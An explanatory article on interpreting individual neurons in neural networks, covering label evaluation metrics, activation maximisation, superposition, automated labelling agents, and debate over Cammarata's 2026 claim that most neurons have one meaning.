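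The researcher can estimate precision by checking 200 random activations, and recall by checking 200 random chemical names found without using the unit. Neither estimate requires labeling a million tokens. With 200 checks, an estimate of 20% is usually within about six percentage points of the true value.

Papers differ on which of these two measures they call precision and which they call recall. Here the unit is treated as a detector for the concept, so the 20% is precision and the 15% is recall. Some papers instead treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will be active, which swaps the two terms.

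### Activation maximisation

A collection of real examples can only contain what someone has already written or photographed. Activation maximisation searches for the input that activates a unit most, whether or not it exists in any collection:

x* = arg max a(x)

Here a(x) is the unit's activation on input x, and x* is the input that makes it largest. The search usually starts from random numbers and repeats one step, called gradient ascent:

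x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The gradient ∂a/∂x shows how fast the activation a rises as each number in the input x increases slightly, and η sets the step size. Training uses gradients to change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

For the first neuron of the brightness network, h1 = ReLU(2x1 − x2 − 0.5), the gradient is (2, −1) wherever the neuron is active. Starting from the picture (0.5, 0.2), with η = 0.1 and brightness limited to between 0 and 1, the search moves to (0.7, 0.1), then (0.9, 0) and finally (1, 0), a picture with a bright left half and a black right half. The activation rises from 0.3 to 0.8, 1.3 and 1.5. If the collection contained no pictures with a dark right half, the top examples might show only that the neuron responds to brightness on the left, and the search would reveal that darkness on the right also matters. But from (0.5, 1), where the neuron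 is inactive, the gradient is zero and the search can't begin. Researchers can avoid this by maximising the sum before the ReLU.

An image model has many input numbers, and searching over raw pixels for an image that strongly activates a unit usually produces fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reduced this problem by searching over the wave patterns that make up an image instead of its pixels. The method also randomly shifted, resized or rotated the image during the search, so that only patterns robust to these changes survived. After 1,000 steps, the images for the "ladybug" output neurons in four image models all showed red and black spots. In MobileNet, one of these models, the images for early layers showed edges and textures, those for middle layers showed grids and honeycombs, and those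 for later layers showed shapes like fur and eyes.

Optimizing a synthetic image to activate a unit helps researchers separate causes from coincidences better than they can with real examples alone. If all of a neuron's top photographs show dogs on grass, researchers can't tell from them whether the grass matters, but a synthetic image with fur and no grass suggests that it doesn't. Like top examples, the method shows only what activates the unit most strongly. It may also find just one of several peaks, so researchers should run it from different starting points. It works less well for text, because text consists of distinct tokens and can't be changed in small steps. For language models, researchers can learn much of the same information by writing test sentences.

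### The sentiment neuron and the BERT illusion

Two older results explain why researchers find single units attractive and why they distrust the examples that activate a unit most strongly. In the first, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a language model on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly the next character. The model was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, with 4,096 units. Its training data had no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, checked which units the classifier relied on, and found one that tracked sentiment.

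A threshold on this unit alone classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 92.30% accuracy. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.88%. Holding the unit at 1 during generation made the model write favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 made it write mostly unfavourable ones. The unit's lowest activations matter as well as its highest, which alone would suggest the label "praise" and miss the unit's response to unfavourable text.

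The examples that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what it responds to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gathered these examples from four text datasets for neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset, but the meaning changed from one dataset to the next. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Randomly chosen directions in BERT's activation space looked just as meaningful as the neurons.

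The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the texts, since any collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the top examples for almost any direction can resemble each other. Researchers can guard against both problems by taking examples from several kinds of text and by asking the same people to label top examples from random directions. If people can label the random directions as well as the units, a coherent list of examples is not evidence that the model uses the unit for that concept.

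### Labelling every neuron with a language model

Reading a unit's examples takes a person minutes, and even GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all of them. Cammarata, who had the initial idea, now argues for a return to studying neurons.

In their method, GPT-4 reads a neuron's top excerpts, with the activation at each token, and writes a short label. A second run of GPT-4 receives only the label and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real values, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* explains that the team mostly avoided scoring by ablation, which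 measures a neuron's effect on the output, because it takes a lot of compute.

OpenAI's announcement of the same title reports that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

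The highest-scoring labels were also less reliable than their scores suggested. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8 on new sentences built for each label. Only 64% of the inputs that fit a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fit its label. In the terms used here, recall was 64% and precision was 50%. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday and active on one about Philadelphia. Labels paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. Among the 300 labels, however, a higher GPT-4 score didn't mean a better result on the new test.

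Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a high score. GPT-4's score used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error will show only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the error has a 99.5% chance of going undetected.

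### Which scores detect a bad label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, generalised this criticism. They showed that 19 published evaluation methods all compare a list of the unit's activations on a set of inputs with a list of whether the label fits each input. The methods differ in which inputs they use, who or what judges the fit, and how they turn the two lists into a score.

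The team then proposed two sanity checks. Each starts with a label that fits the unit well and damages it in a known way. The missing labels test removes the label from half the places where it applies, as if it were too narrow. The extra labels test adds the label at random places until it covers twice as many, as if it were too broad. A trustworthy score should fall in both tests.

The table shows what happens to a unit that is active on all 2,000 occurrences of its concept in a million tokens and nowhere else. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Intersection over union is the number of tokens where the label applies and the unit is active, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

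| Score | Correct label | Half the places missing | Twice as many places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Precision can't detect a label that is too broad, and recall can't detect one that is too narrow. Asking people whether a unit's top examples fit its label, which Oikarinen and colleagues describe as perhaps the most common evaluation, has the same weakness as precision. Accuracy hardly changes, because at almost every token the unit is inactive and the label doesn't apply. In the chemicals example, "names of chemicals" predicts the unit's state correctly at 99.7% of tokens, while predicting that the unit is never active is correct at 99.85%.

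Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines results across all thresholds. Correlation passes only when the inputs are a fair sample. In the team's experiments on real units, making the label too broad lowered ordinary correlation for 99.9% of units, but for only 60% with the mixture of top and random excerpts that Bills and colleagues used.

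Passing the checks is a minimum requirement, so the team also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is guessing. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while correlation on top and random inputs reached 0.66. The team also found that they couldn't detect an overly narrow label using inputs generated from it, which confirms that test sentences need to be combined with natural text.

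Even a good scoring formula can give misleading results if the test inputs contain clues. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. OpenAI's files list each neuron's top excerpts first. A rule that ignored the label and predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, which used the labels. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which makes it look better than it would on fresh data. The result still shows that a method can raise its score by telling top excerpts from random ones, without using any information about which words activate the neuron.

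Chen found a different clue in tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 sparse autoencoder features. Each test shows a language model a passage with some tokens marked and asks whether they fit the feature's label. The software had cut most of the positive passages so that the strongest activation fell on the middle token. A rule that answered yes whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative passages, while the language models were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, and under a more cautious assumption about their positions, the rule scored 88.0%. The language models rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so there is little sign that they were using the clue. But a high score on these tests is weak evidence for a label, because a rule that doesn't use the label can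 also score high.

A simple control repeats the scoring with labels shuffled among units. On natural passages cut at random points, one scoring model had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This gap is good evidence that the model was using the labels. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best result from a rule that ignores the label.

### Agents that test and revise labels

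A model that labels a unit in one shot skips much of the procedure, since it never tries out new inputs. An agent can carry out the whole procedure by proposing a label, writing test inputs, recording the activations and revising the label when a prediction fails.

MAIA, an early agent for image models, could generate and edit pictures as well as look at top examples. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four other methods on 100 neurons in each of two image models. Paid raters marked which pictures fit each label, and the researchers estimated how well these judgements correlated with the neurons' activations across the whole range. MAIA's average correlation was 0.12, while the best method, Linear Explanations, which chooses from a fixed list of concepts, reached 0.19. The researchers suggest that Linear Explanations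 did best because it was the only method designed to explain the whole range, while the methods based on language models concentrated on the top activations. MAIA used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer agent might do better.

Their study also shows that human ratings need care, because raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, one rater with that error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives and 43 or 44 true positives. The researchers therefore chose pictures where the neuron was active or the concept was likely, corrected for this selection in the calculation, and combined two ratings per picture. This cut the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a later version of the study, used three raters per picture and twice as many pictures per neuron.

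*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that labels units in language models. The system writes 12 inputs that should activate a unit and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, ranks competing labels on seven measures, and revises them up to four times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder features. For one feature, the one-shot label was about expressing knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the decisive property was informal French.

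Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main result is less convincing than this example, because up to four revised labels compete with a single original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time. A revised label ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which they present as a consistent improvement. With GPT-4o mini, the figure was only 64%. In one run with Gemini, the original ranked first for 20.5% of features and each of the four revisions for between 17.5% and 24.5%, which is close to an even split. Comparing only the original and the final revision, on held-out text, would be a fairer test.

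Other agents allow for a neuron needing more than one label. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that divides a neuron's top examples into groups, writes a description for each group and refines it using the neuron's activations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) demonstrates a problem with testing agents on known results, using studies of how several parts of a model work together. An agent seemed competitive with human experts, but language models may remember published findings or make informed guesses. A fairer test would use units that nobody has written about and record predictions before the agent sees the activations.

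### What the size of an activation means

The size of a unit's activation may reflect how likely it is that a property is present, how strong the property is, or how many times it has occurred. It may also mean nothing that a researcher can name. An activation of 8 doesn't necessarily mean twice as much of anything as an activation of 4. A list of top examples can look the same in all of these cases.

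A useful first step is to plot how often the label fits in each band of activations. In the chemicals example, the share rises from 5% in the lowest band to 98% in the highest, as we would expect if the size of the activation measured confidence. But a unit that measured how technical a passage is could produce the same pattern, because the most technical passages may contain the most chemical names. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a similar relationship in BERT's neuron 275, where the frequency of one word changed gradually with the activation.

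Controlled sentences can show whether a unit tracks the intensity of a feature or confidence that the feature is present. For a sentiment unit, "decent", "good" and "superb" are all clearly favourable but differ in strength, so a steady rise in activation across them suggests that the unit tracks intensity. To test for confidence, the researcher keeps the strength fixed and makes the sentiment less certain, for example by placing "superb" in a sentence that could be sarcastic. People should rate the sentences for both strength and clarity, because stronger words are often clearer too.

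Radford and colleagues' main result, 92.30% accuracy, depends only on which side of a threshold their sentiment unit's activation falls, so it doesn't show whether the unit measures confidence or intensity. The activations formed two separate clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. However, the IMDB collection leaves out middling reviews, so two clusters could appear either way.

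OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be counting sentences or preparing the model to write a capital letter. The counting explanation is easier to test. A researcher can give the model ten short sentences and record the neuron's activation at each full stop. If the neuron counts sentences, its activation should change in regular steps. Repeating the test with longer sentences shows whether the activation depends on the number of full stops or on the position in the text.

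The size of an activation is sometimes uninformative. Massive activations, for example, barely depend on the text, and normalisation can change a neuron's activation even when the relevant property stays the same. To test whether size matters for a given property, the researcher can take only the tokens where the unit is active and use the activations to predict people's ratings of that property. If shuffling the activations among those tokens makes the predictions no worse, the researcher can treat the unit as either on or off for that property.

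## Judging whether a unit stands for one concept

Some neurons are hard to label with a single concept because the inputs that activate them most strongly fall into seemingly unrelated groups. The best-known case is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google introduced in 2014. Neuron 55 of its layer 4e (usually written 4e:55) responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presented it as a clear example of a polysemantic neuron, and this example helped convince much of the field that networks represent unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

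The distinction affects what a researcher can infer from a high activation. If 4e:55 detects a shape that cats and cars share, a high activation is evidence of that shape. If it detects cats and cars separately, the researcher has to look at other neurons to find out which of them is in the picture.

The agent system *NeuronScope* represents the texts that strongly activate a neuron as K groups, each with its own concept. A neuron with K = 1 stands for one concept, and a polysemantic neuron has a larger K. However, the top examples, whether texts or pictures, don't determine K, because they can be grouped in more than one way. The same pictures form two groups under the labels "cat faces" and "car fronts" but one group under "pointed things".

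Early results for language models suggested that K was usually large or that the neurons had no describable meaning. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a small one-layer model, a rater scored neurons from 0 to 14. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### Superposition

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) how this could work, using a model small enough to solve by hand. The model has to compress a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild the original:

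h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature. The model recovers the features with Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, so it reads each feature along the same direction that stored it. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two feature directions. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature is recovered, and the other entries measure how much one feature interferes with another.

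Suppose there are five features and only two dimensions. If the features are rare and equally important, a good solution spaces the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. With directions of length 1, the product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 for a feature with itself, 0.31 for neighbours at 72°, and −0.81 for features 144° apart. A bias of b = −0.31 cancels the leak between neighbours. Numbering the features in order around the circle gives these results:

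| Active features, each with value 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, 72° apart | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, 144° apart | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, its output is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, which is too low but clearly identifies the right feature. When features 1 and 3 are both active, each suppresses the other. Output 1 is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into zero, and output 3 is zero for the same reason. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its output after the bias is 0.31 even though it is inactive. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same kind of error in a network that packs five concepts into two neurons, where "dog" and "heart" together might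 look like "apple". When all five features are active, their directions cancel and every output is zero.

Superposition is therefore worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. If each of the five is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 98% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. About 1% have a harmful pair, with directions 144° apart. Giving each dimension to a single feature instead would recover two features perfectly and lose the other three. When one feature is active, the average squared error would be 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for the five overlapping directions.

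Each of the two stored numbers, viewed alone, would look polysemantic. If the direction for feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first number is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. All five features change it, and they need not be related. Superposition would explain 4e:55 in the same way. Cats and cars rarely appear in the same part of a picture, so the network can store both in one neuron with little interference.

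The toy model proves that this kind of storage is possible and sometimes efficient, but researchers have to examine a trained network to find out how much of it happens there.

### Why neurons can be special axes

A layer with 1,000 neurons has 1,000 axes, one for each neuron, and infinitely many other directions. One reason to examine the axes first is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

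The axes are special because moving them changes what the network computes, as the two-neuron brightness network shows. On its second picture, the sums inside the neurons are −0.5 and 1.5, the activations are 0 and 1.5, and the network correctly answers B. If we rotate the pair of sums by 45° before the ReLUs and rotate the result back afterwards, the sums become −1.41 and 0.71, the ReLUs give 0 and 0.71, and the rotation back gives activations of 0.5 and 0.5. Logit A is then 1 and logit B is 0.5, so the network wrongly answers A. With a linear step in place of the ReLUs, the two rotations would have cancelled and the answer would have stayed the same.

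The residual stream has no such step. Layers read the stream by taking weighted sums of its entries and write to it by adding vectors. If someone rotated every vector in the stream, and rotated all the weights that read it or write to it in the same way, every weighted sum would stay the same, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. Normalisation doesn't prevent this in most current models, because it divides by a measure of the vector's length, which rotation preserves, and its fixed scales can be merged into the next weight matrix. The rotated model would give identical outputs with different numbers in the stream, so there is no architectural reason for any single entry to mean anything by itself.

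Training can still make some entries of the residual stream different from the rest. Massive activations always appear in the same few entries, which would be unlikely if all directions were equivalent in practice. One likely cause is that the usual training algorithms set the step size for each weight separately, and so treat the axes differently from other directions.

For the same reason, the toy model is limited evidence about neurons. It applies its ReLU only to the outputs and not to the two stored numbers, so rotating the five directions together around the circle changes no output. In this respect, the stored numbers are more like the residual stream than a layer of neurons. Features may well overlap in the stream even if most neurons have one meaning each. A special axis is a good candidate for a single concept but not a certain one, because a network can also learn to use one neuron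 for several things.

### The V-shape reading of 4e:55

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdraws his earlier reading of neuron 4e:55. He describes the piece as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes the passage in which Cammarata returns to a grid of cat and car pictures he had seen hundreds of times. Cammarata spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might all show, and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

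The V-shape interpretation covers more than cats and cars. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

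Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a detailed Chinese account of the essay, explains how the older methods had misled researchers. InceptionV1's training pictures include many cats and dogs, so activation maximisation tended to add whiskers and fur to its synthetic images, and researchers took the neuron for an animal detector. Cammarata constrained the search to follow the path of activations that real pictures produce, and he looked at what suppresses the neuron most as well as what activates it most. Flames, fox faces and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat were at one end, and round faces, balls and wheels were at the other.

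The second change is more informative because a neuron that detects pointed outlines might well respond least to round ones, whereas there is no reason to expect any particular shape to suppress a neuron that responds to a mixture of cats and cars.

Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons there, apparently so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination. Leiphone reports that he used automated agents to help trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, and they feed circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata counts more than a hundred such pose neurons in InceptionV1. He also says that this was the only circuit of its kind he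 ever saw, and that he knows of no other published example.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to superposition. A neuron first learns one thing, then extends to something similar, then to something similar to that. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Leiphone illustrates this with a neuron that starts from yellow rapeseed flowers and extends in several directions, to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, until it also responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

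Superposition and recursive generalization both allow one neuron to respond to very different inputs, but they differ on how those inputs came to share it. Under superposition, a network that runs out of neurons combines features because they don't interfere with each other, and many other combinations would have worked just as well. A researcher who knows which features share a neuron therefore learns almost nothing about what they mean within the network. Under recursive generalization, each new response is close to one the neuron already had, so a researcher can learn something from the grouping.

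Cammarata tested what happens when neurons are scarce. InceptionV1 has no residual stream to carry information around a layer, so all information must pass through every layer. He cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to Leiphone, all ten neurons were interpretable, but they responded to broader features than the original neurons did. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons for circles replaced a set that had made finer distinctions.

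This is good evidence against the simple claim that any shortage of neurons produces mixtures of unrelated features. It is weaker evidence against superposition as the toy model describes it, because overlapping directions help in that model only when features are rare, and curves and circles are common in photographs. Testing a shortage of neurons in a late layer, where features like "pool table" rarely occur, would be a harder test.

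Cammarata found almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, which he attributes to architectural problems and weak tools. After he added later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training images the same, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all of them were broadly interpretable. If other researchers judge these neurons the same way, the result would show that large-scale polysemanticity in this image model was avoidable.

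### The estimates for language models

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have a single main job, though many of these also have minor related responses. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He calls these audits preliminary and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

The 2023 labelling project found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's neurons have one main meaning. With a sample of 500, chance would move that figure by about four percentage points either way, so sample size can't account for the difference.

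Some of the improvement comes from noticing what earlier tools missed. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool examined only the text before each activation. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to appear. Another neuron, in a frontier model, fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. When Cammarata decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and a translation of the Bengali also supported this interpretation.

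These examples show that a seemingly strange mixture can have an explanation, but that finding it may take a lot of work. To learn what a neuron does, a researcher has to decode, translate and look ahead, and one who stops too early will call the neuron polysemantic.

### Objections and replies

#### What counts as one meaning

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that he finds the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and thinks several of its examples still look polysemantic.

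Readers can disagree about how many meanings the "iy" neuron has. The letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" share a history inside the neuron, but they share no property that most other text lacks. A reader who requires a common property will count at least two meanings, while one who accepts a chain of small steps will count one meaning with offshoots.

Cammarata concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that the share of neurons that stand for one concept depends on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks and on what the researcher counts as one concept. For example, the Titanic neuron also activates more weakly for other voyages and steam engines, which could be grouped with the Titanic as one topic or counted as three. He gave a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. He is more interested in why things share a neuron. In smaller sets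 of neurons that he examined more closely, he judged about 97% to be free of arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

That reply works for the scientific question of whether networks combine things arbitrarily, but it helps much less with practical uses such as monitoring. A monitor based on the "iy" neuron would react to both the letters and the phrase, even if the route from one to the other was sensible.

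The figure also depends on counting poles rather than whole neurons. If a gated neuron's positive activations mean one thing and its negative activations mean another, this method counts two successes, although someone counting whole neurons might call the neuron polysemantic. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole.

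#### The changed yardstick

Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. The first is for GPT-2 XL and the second is for Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model. Comparing 1.7% with the 70% figure for GPT-2 XL removes that difference, but at least two others remain. Modern AI tools write better labels than GPT-4 did in 2023. The test has also changed, from whether a label predicts a neuron's activations well enough to whether the neuron has one main meaning. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail the older test, for example because its label describes its strong activations but not its weak ones.

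The neurons of GPT-2 XL haven't changed since 2019, so the increase must come entirely from the tools and the criterion. Researchers could separate the two effects by scoring new labels for the same 500 neurons with the 2023 method, and by judging the 2023 labels against the new criterion. Better tools would explain most of the increase if the new labels reached 40% under the 2023 method, while the new criterion would explain most of it if they reached 5%.

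#### Labels invented after the event

People are good at finding something in common between any two things. Cats and cars are both V-shaped from some angles, but both also have two bright round spots near the front, stand on four supports and appear in many photographs of streets. If nobody had thought of the V shape, one of these other similarities might have seemed convincing. Astral Codex Ten quotes an earlier description of the neuron that included cat legs as well as cat faces. A supporter of the V-shape reading could argue that a pair of legs makes an upside-down V, and that may be true, but a label that can be made to fit new examples so easily needs a stricter test.

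The best reply is to make predictions about inputs that weren't used to form the label. The pool table, the bullet train and the inhibition by round shapes support the V-shape reading in this way, provided Cammarata arrived at the label first. But a few striking examples are much less informative than a count over many new pictures, including the V shapes that fail to activate the neuron.

On 10 November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published a companion paper that makes predictions at scale for language models. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had agents write a description of each neuron. A second model, given only a neuron's description, could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

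Both results are hard to get with an empty label. But random text is the easiest contrast, as the example of politicians and random words showed, so many overly broad labels could also score 95%. Text that produces a record activation shows only that the label fits the peak of a neuron's range, not the middle. In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them, token by token, with values that a model predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have fixed.

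Tigges and colleagues also group a neuron's activations by the neurons that cause them and the neurons they affect, and count each group as a mode. Most neurons have only one mode, or one that has far more effect than the others. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Modes are a better basis for comparison than concepts, because what counts as one concept depends partly on the person counting. Other researchers can trace the same connections and check whether they find the same modes.

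#### Neurons in combination

Nanda also objects that a neuron may play a different role when it fires together with others. This objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and far more groups of three or four, so nobody can check the combinations one by one.

Cammarata expects the problem to get easier as more neurons receive labels, because each explanation has to fit those around it, like answers in a crossword. He suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter most. He thinks a concept like deception probably consists of many finer pieces, which researchers will recognise only when they know the neighbouring neurons. This is a reasonable account of how labels could become more reliable, but it gives no guarantee about combinations that nobody has examined. Cammarata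 himself calls it highly speculative that this approach might be most of what the field needs.

Other researchers doubt the wider conclusions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. His figure doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, because identifying most of a model's parts is different from explaining how they produce its behavior.

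### Whether neurons are a sparse basis

Researchers can also gather evidence without interpreting individual neurons, by looking for the smallest set of units that accounts for a model's correct answer to a question. If the network stores each concept across hundreds of neurons, as superposition suggests, this set should be very large when the units are neurons and much smaller when they are features from a sparse autoencoder's large dictionary.

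Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the neurons of language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found them as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders. They then built a method for tracing circuits, the groups of connected units that produce a behaviour, directly from neurons. The method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a neuron's activation changed slightly. Because it works directly on neurons, it needs no second network and avoids the error that a sparse autoencoder introduces when it reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

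Tigges and colleagues report a related result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose neurons are divided among many experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each run raised the model's loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations, at least for the model's average performance. A small average increase in loss could still hide a large effect on rare texts, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

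Measuring sparsity answers a narrower question than the one Cammarata asked. A neuron that responds to cats and, for no reason, to cars could be among the twenty neurons that matter for a picture of a cat and also among the twenty that matter for a picture of a car. Both circuits would be small even though the neuron was an arbitrary mixture. Arora and colleagues give a good reason to begin with neurons, but researchers still have to find out what each one represents.

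### Telling a broad concept from an arbitrary mixture

The two accounts of 4e:55 make the same prediction for a pointed cat face, so a researcher needs pictures on which they disagree:

| Picture | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Active | Active |
| Face of a round-headed cat with folded ears | Inactive | Active |
| Open pair of scissors | Active | Inactive |
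| Dinner plate | Inactive | Inactive |

The researcher can use the middle two rows to decide between the two accounts, though the answer may fall between them. Suppose the average activations in the four rows are 9 (both), 3 (cat only), 4 (V shape only) and 0 (neither). The V shape then adds 4 when there is no cat and 6 when there is one, while the cat adds 3 without the V shape and 5 with it. "V shapes" would be a good first label but an incomplete one, because something else about cats would also activate the neuron. With enough pictures in each row, the researcher can report both effects instead of choosing one label.

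If the activation changes smoothly between examples, that also suggests the unit stands for one broad concept. The researcher can draw a plain V, open it gradually until it becomes a straight line, and record the activation at each step. A shape detector should respond to the V and weaken steadily as it opens. There is no reason to expect a unit that responds to a mixture of cats and cars to respond to any of these drawings. In a language model, the researcher can write a series of sentences that move step by step from one group of top examples to the other, and check whether the activation persists or drops to zero in between.

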